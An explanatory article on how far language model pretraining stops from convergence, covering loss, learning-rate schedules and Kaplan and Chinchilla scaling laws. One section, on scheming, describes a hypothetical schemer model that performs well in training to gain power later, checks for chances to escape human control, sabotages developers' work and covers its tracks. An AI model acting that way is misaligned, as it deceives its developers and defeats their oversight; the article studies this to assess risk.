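# How far language model pretraining stops from convergence

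## Background: the end of a pretraining run and the scheming question

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of development, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text (web pages, academic papers, code). Post-training then turns this raw predictor into something that answers questions and follows instructions. When pretraining stops, the predictions are usually still improving. How much further they could have improved matters to whoever pays for the computers, and it also bears on an argument in AI safety about whether training would weed out a model that behaves well only in order to gain power later.

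### Predicting the next token

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives an example in which training raises the probability of "jumps" after "The quick brown fox", and then of "over" after "The quick brown fox jumps". The correct next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data.

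The loss measures a model's error as its average surprise per predicted token. Surprise, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0 nats for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half and 4.61 for one in a hundred. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.02. The surprises are 0.51, 1.39 and 3.91 nats, and the loss is their mean, 1.94 nats. This corresponds to a probability of 0.144, the geometric mean of the three. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that gave each of them equal probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A lower loss is better, but cutting it by 0.01 nats raises the typical probability of the right token by only about 1 percent in relative terms, here from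 0.144 to 0.146.

A language model's predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which there may be billions. Training adjusts them by gradient descent, which computes the loss on a batch of text, works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower that loss, and moves each parameter slightly in that direction. Each update is called a step, and the number of tokens used in it is the batch size. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) uses the common picture of a landscape in which height represents loss and each step follows the steepest way down. Most developers use a refinement called AdamW, which adapts the size of the step for each parameter separately.

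Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained their standard runs for 250,000 steps with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch, or 131 billion tokens in total. Their full training set held only about 22 billion tokens, so such a run made nearly six complete passes, or epochs, through it. More recent runs tend to be much larger and to repeat much less data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its data and training logs. The 7-billion-parameter version trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in a single epoch, at about 4 million tokens per batch, which took 1.4 to 1.5 million steps. When a run doesn't repeat data, the training loss is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text, because every batch is new to the model. Once a run repeats data, developers need a separate validation loss,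 computed on text kept out of training.

### A stop that developers plan

How far each training step moves the parameters depends on a setting called the learning rate, which developers change over the run according to a schedule. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, they raised it from zero to a peak of 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of that peak. They lowered it because each batch is only a small sample of text, so the direction computed from it is partly due to chance. Large steps make fast progress at the start, but near the bottom of a valley in the loss they keep carrying the parameters from one side to the other, and smaller steps let them settle.

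A cosine schedule requires choosing the stopping point in advance, because the learning rate depends on the total number of steps. In the usual form, the rate at step t is half the peak multiplied by 1 + cos(πt/T), where T is the total number of steps after the warm-up. The rate falls to half the peak at the midpoint and to zero at T, so the parameters nearly stop moving by then whether or not the loss could go lower.

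Some developers prefer a more flexible schedule, warmup-stable-decay, in which the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and falls only in a final phase. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a set of Japanese and English models, explains that the final token budget of a long training programme may change, while a cosine schedule requires a predefined end. Its main model was trained with a final decay of 100,000 steps. *Training for the Model You Return* (2026) notes that the loss drops sharply during the decay, so the curve before it overstates the loss the model could reach. It also notes that starting the decay commits the rest of the run to a single token budget. With this schedule too, developers decide when to finish, and the shape of the loss curve does not determine it.

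Developers decide when to stop pretraining mostly by counting chips, days, money and text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) observed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a developer often knows the computing budget in advance, as a number of chips and a length of time, and can usually train a large model only once. According to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the makers of a Tamil language model had a cap of $5,000. They planned 43.5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and 6.5 billion of decay, and the run took 149 hours and cost $4,765. The supply of text set the target for Olmo 3. The team began the 7-billion-parameter run on a cosine schedule meant for 5 trillion tokens, then stretched the second half so that the run would end after exactly one epoch. The 32-billion-parameter run had a schedule for 5.93 trillion tokens, but the team stopped it at 5.5 trillion,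 when the learning rate was already within 4 percent of its intended final value. That run had taken more than 44 days, most of them on 1,024 graphics processors. At the speed that Ettinger and colleagues report, another 5.5 trillion tokens would have taken about 32 more days on the same machines and cost about $1.6 million at their price of $2 per processor-hour. They put the cost of the whole model, including post-training, at $2.75 million.

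*TokEval* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), trained each model on about 9.2 billion tokens, then trained five of them on a further 10 billion to check whether the loss had reached a plateau. Validation loss improved for all five, but the ranking of the tokenizers stayed the same and scores on mathematics and coding stayed close to the floor, so the team kept the shorter budget. The models were small, so this check is weak evidence of how much improvement remains after a run of several trillion tokens.

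There is also a more principled reason to stop early. Past a certain point, extra compute lowers the loss more when it goes into a larger model than when it goes into more training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues, under the heading "Convergence is inefficient", concluded that the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute comes from a very large model that stops well short of convergence. Hoffmann and colleagues thought that large models should see far more tokens than Kaplan's group recommended, but agreed that developers should not train them to the lowest loss they can reach. The split between model size and training tokens that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute is called compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues' result is usually summarized as 20 training tokens per parameter, the figure in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026). Actual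 ratios vary widely, from 20 for the Tamil model to about 170 for the larger Olmo 3 and about 850 for the smaller one. This is partly because a small model takes less compute to run after training, which can justify training it for longer than the loss alone would.

### Why the curve has no natural end

The planned end of a pretraining run matters because the loss keeps falling slowly, rather than levelling off at a point after which developers could safely stop. Kaplan and colleagues found that, after an initial transient, training curves follow power laws. In their fitted formula, one part of the loss depends only on the size of the model, and the other shrinks in proportion to 1/S^0.76, where S is the number of training steps (strictly, the number needed with very large batches). Formulas like this, which predict loss from model size, tokens or compute, are known as scaling laws.

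An exponent of 0.76 means that each doubling of the steps removes about 41 percent of what remains of the shrinking part. If that part were, hypothetically, 0.100 nats at 100,000 steps, it would be 0.059 at 200,000, 0.035 at 400,000, and 0.021 at 800,000. The first doubling takes 100,000 steps and removes 0.041 nats, while the last takes 400,000 steps and removes 0.014, so each step in the last doubling removes roughly a twelfth as much. A process like radioactive decay would instead lose 41 percent with every additional 100,000 steps. By one million steps, it would have less than 1 percent of the original 0.100 nats left, compared with 17 percent for the power law.

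The loss curve flattens without ever becoming flat, and no step marks the end of learning. On an ordinary plot the later part looks nearly level, mostly because the same gain now takes so many more steps. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the loss must level off somewhere above zero. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. How far a run stops from convergence therefore depends on whether convergence means a curve that looks level, the lowest loss a model of that size could reach, or something stricter. Estimates of the loss beyond the last training step come from extending a fitted curve, and how far it is extended matters a good deal.

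### What a schemer is, and why it would cost something

The link to AI safety is through what Carlsmith (2023), in the report *Scheming AIs*, calls a schemer, a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems, in pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. He compares models in training with people at work. An engineer may do a good job because she cares about widgets, because she likes getting good performance reviews, or because good reviews lead to a raise and eventually a nicer house. The widgets may be identical in all three cases. A schemer is like the engineer who wants the house, except that it wants power. Because it behaves well in training, tests of its behavior may not reveal it.

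Nobody knows how likely scheming is. Carlsmith's gut estimate was about 25 percent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human, aware of its own situation, and trained by ordinary methods on varied real-world tasks. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses the term deceptive alignment for nearly the same pattern and calls it the risk that most concerns its writers, but rates the path to it anywhere from "very unlikely to plausible". Experiments so far have done little to settle the question. As *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) explains, researchers have studied scheming through model organisms, which are models built to show the behaviour. In one well-known case, they used demonstrations to train a model to deceive. Such an experiment can show whether later training removes a deceptive policy, but not whether one would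 arise unprompted.

Alignment researchers care about how thorough training is because of what they call the speed argument. A schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip. In Carlsmith's account, it has to work out from its distant goal that it should do well in training, and it has to keep checking whether it can escape human control yet, without falling for traps set by developers. If it also sabotages their work in the meantime, it has to cover its tracks. All this takes computation, which is limited for each token, and none of it helps the model predict or score better. An otherwise identical model that didn't scheme should therefore perform slightly better, and training favours better performance. Carlsmith's toy estimate for the first piece of reasoning is about a tenth of a percent of the model's computation. He thinks this disadvantage probably outweighs the main advantage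 he sees for schemers, which is that they can have simpler goals. But he also thinks both effects could be too small to matter compared with more mundane choices, such as "how early you stop training".

Carlsmith's *On "slack" in training* uses "slack" to mean the looseness in training that lets small inefficiencies survive. It compares a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind with one where people drink martinis at lunch and need to turn a profit only now and then. A schemer wastes effort, which is a strong reason to expect that training will not produce one when there is little slack, but a weak reason when there is a lot. Carlsmith writes mainly about reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its behaviour, but says that most of the discussion also applies to next-token prediction. He guesses that pretraining has less slack than reinforcement learning, and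 that developers could plausibly control the amount, for example by training longer and on more data. He offers no measurement for either claim.

Even if longer training removes wasted computation, the distance between a run's planned stop and convergence may not show how much waste remains. Gradient descent works on all of a model's faults at once and need not fix them in order of size. A run that ends well short of its lowest possible loss might have removed a small redundant computation long before, while a run that has almost reached that loss might still carry one, because the benefit of removing it is too small to stand out from the noise between batches. It is uncertain both how large the remaining distance is and whether it determines if a small redundant computation survives.

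## What convergence can mean when the loss keeps falling

Whether a pretraining run has converged depends on what it was supposed to converge to. People use the word for at least five things:

1. The loss curve looks flat. Over some recent stretch of training, the loss has fallen by less than some small amount.
2. The gradient is zero, or the weights (another name for the parameters) have stopped moving.
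3. The loss has come down to the converged loss, which a model of this size and recipe would approach with unlimited fresh text and unlimited steps.
4. The validation loss has reached its lowest point for a fixed dataset, so further passes through the same text would raise it.
5. The loss has reached the entropy floor, which is what a perfect predictor would still score because text is partly unpredictable.

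A run can meet one of these standards and miss another by a wide margin. A toy curve with realistic numbers makes this easier to see. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the final losses of their runs with the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant E should correspond to the entropy floor. A/N^α is the size term, the part of the loss due to the model being finite, and B/D^β is the training term, which is there because the run ends after finitely many tokens and steps. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted this formula at the research organisation Epoch AI, using 240 runs whose losses they read off a plot in the original paper. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the dimensions of Hoffmann's best-known model, Chinchilla, their fit gives a floor of 1.82 nats, a size term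 of about 0.08 and a training term of about 0.08. The floor and the size term add up to a converged loss of 1.90. If t measures the length of training, with t = 1 at the end of the run, the curve is

L(t) = 1.90 + 0.08 t^(−0.37)

The exponent is about half the 0.76 that Kaplan and colleagues found for steps, so the gap closes more slowly here. Doubling the length of the run removes about 23 percent of the gap.

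| Length of training (t) | Loss (nats) | Still above 1.90 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.088 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 2.003 | 0.103 |
| 0.9 | 1.983 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 1.980 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 1.962 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 1.934 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 1.915 | 0.015 |

Hoffmann's group fitted the final losses of separate runs, each with a learning-rate schedule matched to its own length. So, strictly, 1.983 at t = 0.9 is the loss at which a run planned to be a tenth shorter would finish. A full-length run would have a somewhat higher loss at that point because its learning rate would still be falling, and the toy curve ignores this difference.

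### A curve that looks flat

The toy run ends with its loss 0.08 nats above the converged loss, 25 times the 0.003 nats by which the loss falls over the last tenth of the run. Most people looking at a plot would call the curve flat by then, because Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 nats between runs that differ only in their random seed.

That ratio doesn't depend on where the run stops. On a power law with an exponent of 0.37, the gain over the last tenth is always about 4 percent of what is left. If the run were ten times as long, its last tenth would gain only 0.0014 nats and the plot would look flatter, but 0.034 nats would remain. With an exponent of 0.76, the remaining gap would be 12 times the last gain instead of 25. So a flat stretch can be used to estimate the remaining gap only if the exponent is known, and the exponent comes from a fit.

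How flat a loss curve looks also depends on the window measured. The toy run improves by 0.003 nats in its last tenth but by 0.023 in its second half, which is as large as the seed-to-seed variation and would show on most plots. Stopping when the loss has improved by less than 0.005 nats over the last tenth is a good rule for budgeting. It would stop the toy run at t = 1, but it would also have stopped a run a third as long, when 0.12 nats remained.

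### Weights that never settle

Optimization theory uses a stricter standard, the stationary point. This is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the loss, averaged over all the training data, is zero, so no small change to the weights would lower the loss appreciably. In practice, theorists require the norm of the gradient, its overall size, to be below some small number. The toy run doesn't reach a stationary point at any finite t, because its loss is still falling and so its gradient isn't zero. However, a loss can stop falling without the gradient being near zero.

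Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on ImageNet photos for 90 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold every 30. Within each 30-epoch stretch, the loss settled but the gradient norm stayed about the same. To check whether the run was too short, they held the learning rate at 0.01 for 300 epochs. The loss made no clear progress after about 50 epochs, and the gradient still did not vanish. They found the same pattern in Transformer-XL, an early language model, trained on Wikipedia text with a cosine schedule and with three constant learning rates. A gradient computed on a small sample looks larger than it is, and on ImageNet the estimated norm fell from 2.68 to 0.70 as they enlarged the sample. By then it had nearly stopped falling, well short of zero.

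Part of the explanation is gradient noise, the chance error in a gradient computed from one batch. Suppose a single weight is at distance x from the minimum of the loss ½hx², where h is the curvature. Each step moves the weight by the learning rate η times (hx + error), where the error has variance σ². Near the minimum, the error outweighs the slope hx, so the weight keeps fluctuating. Its average loss is about ησ²/4 above the minimum when η is small. With h and σ both equal to 1, the excess is 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at 0.01. Larger batches also reduce the excess, because σ² is inversely proportional to batch size.

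So a plateau at a fixed learning rate may only be the level at which noise and slope balance, and lowering the rate can start the loss falling again, as it did at each cut in the ImageNet run. But Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient norm, the noise and the curvature were all larger at a smaller learning rate. The valley picture predicts a smaller gradient, so real loss landscapes evidently aren't one smooth valley.

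The paper instead defines convergence by whether the distribution of the weights settles, rather than the weights themselves. Its example is gradient descent on 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, which has no sampling noise. With a step size of 0.01, the two parameters go to a fixed point. With 0.04, twice the threshold below which theory guarantees convergence, they hop among a few points forever. The loss at each step keeps jumping, but its average over time is steady. A distribution of weights that one more update leaves unchanged is called an invariant measure. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the change in loss per step, averaged over the run, shrinks towards zero even if the gradient does not. The theorem doesn't establish whether the loss at which this happens is close to the lowest possible, so it gives no information about the 0.08 nats.

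A network may also never reach a stationary point because there may be none nearby. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) considers networks with normalization layers, which rescale the signal passing through them, trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, often use both. Normalization makes the output independent of the overall scale of certain weights, so shrinking those weights always lowers the loss by reducing the penalty without changing the output. In practice, programmers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. This creates stationary points, but only in regions so sharply curved that ordinary step sizes can't stay in them. The loss can still go down over the long run, but not smoothly.

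Later work has mostly supported the finding, with exceptions. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different starting points at a constant learning rate. The weights followed quite different paths, but test accuracy settled into the same range for all four. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, pretrained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for a million steps. The gradient norm hardly fell, although the loss kept improving. The gradient norm did fall in their other language model, BERT, when they used AdamW. Zhang's own group also found that the gradient goes to zero on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset that the network can fit almost perfectly. Pretraining on trillions of fresh tokens is much more like the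 ImageNet case, since the model comes nowhere near fitting its text. Still, the larger Olmo 3 model has about 250 times as many parameters as that GPT-2, so it is a guess that its gradient behaves the same way.

Weights that stop moving are no better evidence of convergence, since a cosine schedule that ends at a learning rate of zero stops them anyway. Chandramoorthy and colleagues keep the learning rate constant in their analysis because a rate that vanishes quickly can force the weights to settle at arbitrary points, whatever the loss there.

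### The best loss for a model of this size

For the question of how much further a given model could have gone, the relevant standard is the converged loss. Kaplan and colleagues measure the distance to it with a convergence factor f, defined by

final loss = (1 + f) × converged loss

In the toy run, the convergence gap is 0.08 nats, and f is 0.08/1.90, or 4.2 percent. Both numbers are extrapolated, since nobody has trained a model on unlimited text, so any error in the fit affects both.

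Kaplan's group assumed that researchers who trained a model until it appeared to have converged came within roughly 2 percent of the converged loss. Getting the toy run that close would take about 7.5 times as much training. Getting it within 0.01 nats, or about half a percent, would take about 276 times as much. Because the loss follows a power law, any such standard takes a lot of training to meet, and the choice between 2 percent and half a percent matters far more than one might expect.

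Changing the tokenizer should multiply every loss by roughly the same factor, which changes the gap in nats but not the percentage f, because f is a ratio. However, f shrinks when the text gets less predictable. Kaplan and colleagues imagine appending a string of random tokens to every context, which would raise the loss by a constant that no training could remove. If it raised the toy losses by 1 nat, the converged loss would be 2.90, the gap would still be 0.08, and f would drop from 4.2 to 2.8 percent with no change in the model's skill. For this reason they suggest that distance from the noise floor is the more meaningful measure. By that measure the toy run looks much less finished. It ends 0.16 nats above the fitted floor of 1.82, and longer training alone would remove half of that.

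Hoffmann and colleagues describe the size term as the shortfall of a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters, but they fitted it to ordinary runs with their own optimizer and data. The converged loss is therefore the loss that their recipe would approach. The fit can't rule out that some other setting of the same 70 billion parameters, one that gradient descent would never reach, predicts text better. A better optimizer would also lower the converged loss itself.

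### The lowest validation loss on a fixed dataset

When a developer has limited text, the model sees the same documents repeatedly. Past some point it learns their quirks instead of language in general, so the validation loss starts to rise. Researchers can observe the minimum before that rise, unlike the converged loss. Kaplan and colleagues did this by training a 36-layer model on subsets of their data and ending each run once the test loss stopped falling.

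The toy curve has no such minimum because it describes training on fresh text and falls at every t. Applying this standard would require adding an overfitting term to the curve.

Reaching the minimum test loss on a fixed dataset doesn't show that a model is close to the converged loss. According to the formula Kaplan's group fitted to their early-stopped runs, a model of 300 million parameters that trains to its best test loss on 2.2 billion tokens ends about 7 percent above what it would reach with unlimited text. With ten times the data, the excess is about 1 percent. These values are computed from the fit, not measured. The run on 2.2 billion tokens has converged in the sense that more training on its data would make its test loss worse, but it is further from the converged loss than the toy run, whose loss is still falling.

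### The entropy floor

The last standard is not limited to a given model. The toy run can't reach the floor, however long it trains, because the size term stays at 0.08 nats. Getting the loss below 1.90 would take a larger model.

How high is the floor? Three estimates are in circulation, and all of them are extrapolations:

- Kaplan and colleagues put it at roughly 1.7 nats per token. Their formulas contained no floor, but two of them contradicted each other at very large scale. One predicted the loss of a run that spends its compute well, the other the loss that the amount of text in such a run would allow, and the two lines crossed at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. They conjectured that models would by then have extracted all the reliable information in the text, and warned that the numbers could be off by an order of magnitude.
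- Hoffmann and colleagues got 1.69 as the constant E in their fit.
- Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, from their refit.

The closeness of the first two numbers is probably a coincidence and doesn't confirm either one. The crossing behind the 1.7 depends on the amount of training text growing very slowly with compute, which Hoffmann's results contradict. The two groups also measured different things. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how much text a token covers. Kaplan's tokens averaged 4.3 characters, which makes 1.7 nats per token about 0.40 nats per character. A tokenizer averaging 3.5 characters would give the same predictor a loss of 1.38 on the same text. Loss also depends on the kind of text, since a corpus full of code and boilerplate is more predictable than one made of essays, and on the length of the context, since the first words of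 a document are harder to guess than later ones. Kaplan's group averaged over stretches of 1,024 tokens.

The difference between 1.69 and 1.82 comes from the fitting rather than from anything above, because both estimates use largely the same runs. Hoffmann's group averaged the errors over their data points instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed. The refit also has limits. Its losses were read from the colours of points on a plot, which is accurate to about 0.01 nats, and the colour scale begins at 2.00, so the estimated floor is well below any loss in the data. The two estimates differ by 0.12 nats, more than the toy run's entire convergence gap, so there is very little support for a claim that a model is within a tenth of a nat of the floor.

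### Why compute-optimal is something else

A compute-optimal run has the lowest loss among runs that use the same compute. More tokens would still lower its loss, and so would more parameters, so being compute-optimal doesn't mean that a run has converged and isn't a sixth item for the list. At the compute-optimal split, adding tokens and adding parameters lower the loss equally per unit of extra compute, so trading one for the other gains nothing.

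A run can therefore move towards convergence and away from compute-optimality at the same time. If the toy model trained for ten times as long, its loss would fall from 1.980 to 1.934 and f from 4.2 to 1.8 percent. The extra compute would have lowered the loss further if it had been used to train a larger model.

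## The gap that remains at the compute-optimal stopping point

A developer who divides a compute budget well between model size and training data stops while the loss is still falling. Fitted scaling laws estimate, by extrapolation, how much further it could have fallen. Kaplan and colleagues estimate this gap at a fixed 10 percent of the converged loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula puts it at about half of the loss above the entropy floor. For Chinchilla, that is between 0.04 and 0.16 nats, depending on who fitted the constants.

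### A fixed 10 percent

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their training curves with the sum of two power laws:

L = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

N is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors, and S is the number of training steps. N_c (65 trillion) and S_c (2,100) are fitted constants. We call the part with N the size term and the part with S the training term. With unlimited steps the training term goes to zero, so in this formula the converged loss equals the size term.

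A run costs roughly 6 × N × B × S arithmetic operations, where B is the batch size in tokens. For a given budget and batch size, a model with 1 percent more parameters gets 1 percent fewer steps. The extra parameters lower the size term by 0.077 percent of its value, and the missing steps raise the training term by 0.76 percent of its value. It pays to enlarge the model for as long as the saving exceeds the cost. At the best split they are equal:

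0.077 × size term = 0.76 × training term

The training term is therefore 0.077/0.76, or about 10 percent, of the size term, so the run ends about 10 percent above its converged loss. The most efficient batch size depends on the loss the run reaches, which complicates this a little, but at the best split a small change in model size doesn't change the loss, so the best batch size doesn't change either.

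The percentage gap between a compute-optimal model's loss and its converged loss doesn't depend on the compute budget or the model size. According to the formula, a compute-optimal model with a billion parameters stops 0.24 nats, or about 10%, above a converged loss of 2.35, and a much larger one stops the same percentage above a lower converged loss.

Kaplan and colleagues compared stopping about 10 percent above the converged loss with what they took to be common practice, training to within about 2 percent of it. Suppose two runs reach the same loss, one under each rule. The training term makes up 1/11 of the loss in the early-stopping run and 1/51 in the other, so it can be 4.6 times as large. With an exponent of 0.76, the early-stopping run needs about 7.5 times fewer steps (they give 7.7, from a rounded ratio). Its converged loss must be about 7 percent lower, which takes 2.7 times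 as many parameters because the size exponent is so small. Each step then takes 2.7 times as much compute, but the early-stopping run still uses about 65 percent less compute in total.

Stopping at the compute-optimal point saves a lot of compute compared with training to within 2 percent of the converged loss, but the compute needed changes little for model sizes near the optimum. By the same formula, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. At the small end of that range, the run stops about 6 percent above its converged loss, and at the large end about 17 percent. So even if the formula is exactly right, one nearly compute-optimal run could have a convergence gap almost three times as large as another's.

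The derivation predicts that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.71, and the group measured 0.73 by comparing actual runs. This agreement supports the exponents but doesn't directly test the 10 percent figure, because nobody trained these models on unlimited text to see where the loss would end up.

Another problem is that the equation has no entropy floor, so it implies that an infinitely large model would predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues knew this could not be right, but wrote that they did not know the minimum loss because their models showed no sign of approaching it. If part of their size term is really unpredictability in the text, a larger model can't remove that part, and it shouldn't count in the trade-off between parameters and steps.

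### Half of what lies above the floor

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, explicitly includes the floor as E. Their appendix derives the three terms by comparing three predictors. A perfect predictor has a loss of E. The best transformer with N parameters has a loss higher than that by the size term, A/N^α. The transformer produced by a single pass over D tokens has a loss higher still by the training term, B/D^β, which they attribute to the transformer being "not trained to convergence".

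For training methods of this general kind, the appendix cites 1/√D, an exponent of 0.5, as the fastest rate at which the training term is guaranteed to shrink. The fitted exponent was only 0.28, and the paper recommends that future training methods aim to raise it. A better optimizer could therefore affect both the size of the gap and how quickly it closes.

The optimality condition follows in the same way as before. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so 1 percent more parameters means 1 percent fewer tokens. This lowers the size term by α percent of its value and raises the training term by β percent of its value. At the best split,

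α × size term = β × training term

so the convergence gap is α/β times the size term. The floor has dropped out, because neither choice affects it. With the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, α/β is 1.19, and in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues it is 0.95. In both cases roughly half of the loss above the floor is there because the run stopped, and the other half because the model is finite.

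The same condition gave a fixed gap of 10 percent earlier, but now the size term is only a small part of the converged loss. It shrinks as models grow while the floor stays constant, so the percentage gap shrinks too. On the refit, a compute-optimal model with 1 billion parameters ends about 16 percent above its converged loss. The gap is about 8 percent at 10 billion parameters, 4 percent at 70 billion, and 1.7 percent at a trillion. The runs behind the fit stopped at around 16 billion parameters, so the figures for 70 billion and a trillion also depend on the formula holding for much larger models.

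### Chinchilla, worked four ways

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On the refit, its size term is 482 / (70 billion)^0.3478, or about 0.081 nats, and its training term is 2,085 / (1.4 trillion)^0.3658, or about 0.075 nats, which the toy curve rounded to 0.08. The converged loss is 1.82 + 0.08, or 1.90 nats, so Chinchilla's loss is 4 percent above its converged loss.

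The constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues are rounded. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values in comments in the original paper's source file, including a β of 0.2849 instead of 0.28. Because 1.4 trillion raised to the power 0.0049 is 1.15, the rounded exponent inflates the training term by 15 percent. With the unrounded constants, the gap is 0.142 nats, or 8 percent. The table also includes a second version of the refit, with five runs that the main one leaves out.

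| Constants | Floor (nats) | Size term (nats) | Convergence gap (nats) | Gap as a share of converged loss | Predicted final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 9.2% | 1.94 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 8.0% | 1.92 |
| Main refit | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 4.0% | 1.97 |
| Refit with five more runs | 1.89 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 2.1% | 2.01 |

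The numbers in the table are fits evaluated at Chinchilla's dimensions, not measurements of Chinchilla. The fits have almost identical size terms but differ in the floor and the training term, and those with a higher floor have a smaller gap. This is expected because, over a limited range of token counts, a power-law term that shrinks by about a fifth with each doubling is hard to distinguish from a constant plus a smaller term that shrinks somewhat faster. The runs therefore determine the total fairly well but constrain its division between floor and gap much less.

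Whether Chinchilla was compute-optimal also depends on the fit. On the main refit, α times the size term is 0.0283 and β times the training term is 0.0275. These are nearly equal, so the model is almost exactly at the optimum. With the unrounded original constants, the two products are 0.029 and 0.041, so a smaller model trained on more text would have been better. The best split of the same compute would have been about 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. This would have lowered the predicted loss by only 0.003 nats, but it would have reduced the remaining gap from 0.14 nats to 0.12.

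### What it costs to close the gap

Training the same model on k times as many tokens divides the gap by k^β. With β at 0.366, as in the main refit, halving the gap takes about 6.65 times the tokens. Chinchilla would need 9.3 trillion tokens to reduce its gap from 0.075 nats to 0.038. Cutting the gap to a tenth would take about 540 times the tokens, or roughly 760 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion.

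These multipliers are very sensitive to β. With the original exponent of 0.285, halving the gap takes 11.4 times the tokens and a tenfold cut takes about 3,200 times. With 0.452, the exponent from the refit with five more runs, the multipliers are 4.6 and about 160. A fit with a larger gap also closes it more slowly, so the differences compound. Bringing Chinchilla within 0.05 nats of its converged loss would take about 4.3 trillion tokens under the main refit and about 55 trillion with the original constants.

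With 6.65 times Chinchilla's compute, a developer could train the same 70-billion-parameter model on 9.3 trillion tokens, but a larger model would do slightly better. The main refit predicts a loss of 1.936 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.929 for the best choice, a model of about 193 billion parameters trained on 3.4 trillion tokens. The larger model would still be 0.054 nats, or 2.9 percent, above its own converged loss.

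### Why the two groups disagreed

For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of a little over three. If Hoffmann and colleagues are right, following Kaplan's rule leaves models further from convergence than their compute budget justifies.

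Hoffmann and colleagues put much of the blame on the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues ran nearly all of their models for the same number of steps, and fitted the whole curve after the warm-up as if each point were the end of a shorter run. But halfway through a cosine schedule the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than a run planned to end there would have reached. As a result, the curve seems to drop steeply towards its end, which probably helps explain the high exponent of 0.76, and training beyond that point looks less useful than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues found in their experiments that a schedule more than 25 percent longer than the run clearly hurt the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had listed a related caveat, that they had not tried higher learning rates for runs that stopped short of convergence.

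The later fits also used larger models. Most had more than 500 million parameters, while many of the models in the earlier fits had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the relation between compute and best model size curves slightly, so projections from small models differ from projections from large ones.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also reports a direct test of the two rules at a budget of 10^21 operations. It compares a model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size the older rule recommended, with one of 2.80 billion, close to the size the paper's own rule recommended. The budget allows about 35 billion training tokens for the larger model and about 60 billion for the smaller, which finished with the lower loss. This is one comparison at a modest scale, but it uses the measured losses of two finished runs and doesn't depend on a fitted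 curve.

Later papers found further causes. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, summarize work by Porian and others (2024), which traced discrepancies to how researchers counted operations, how long the warm-up lasted and how they tuned the training settings at each scale. How researchers count parameters also matters a great deal. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, report that the fitted size exponent rose from 0.072 to 0.152 when Porian's group included the output layer's parameters. Pearce and Song (2024) saw it rise from 0.135 to 0.366 when they included embeddings. Embeddings make up a larger share of small models than of large ones, so counting them makes small models look proportionally bigger and the loss seem to fall faster with size.

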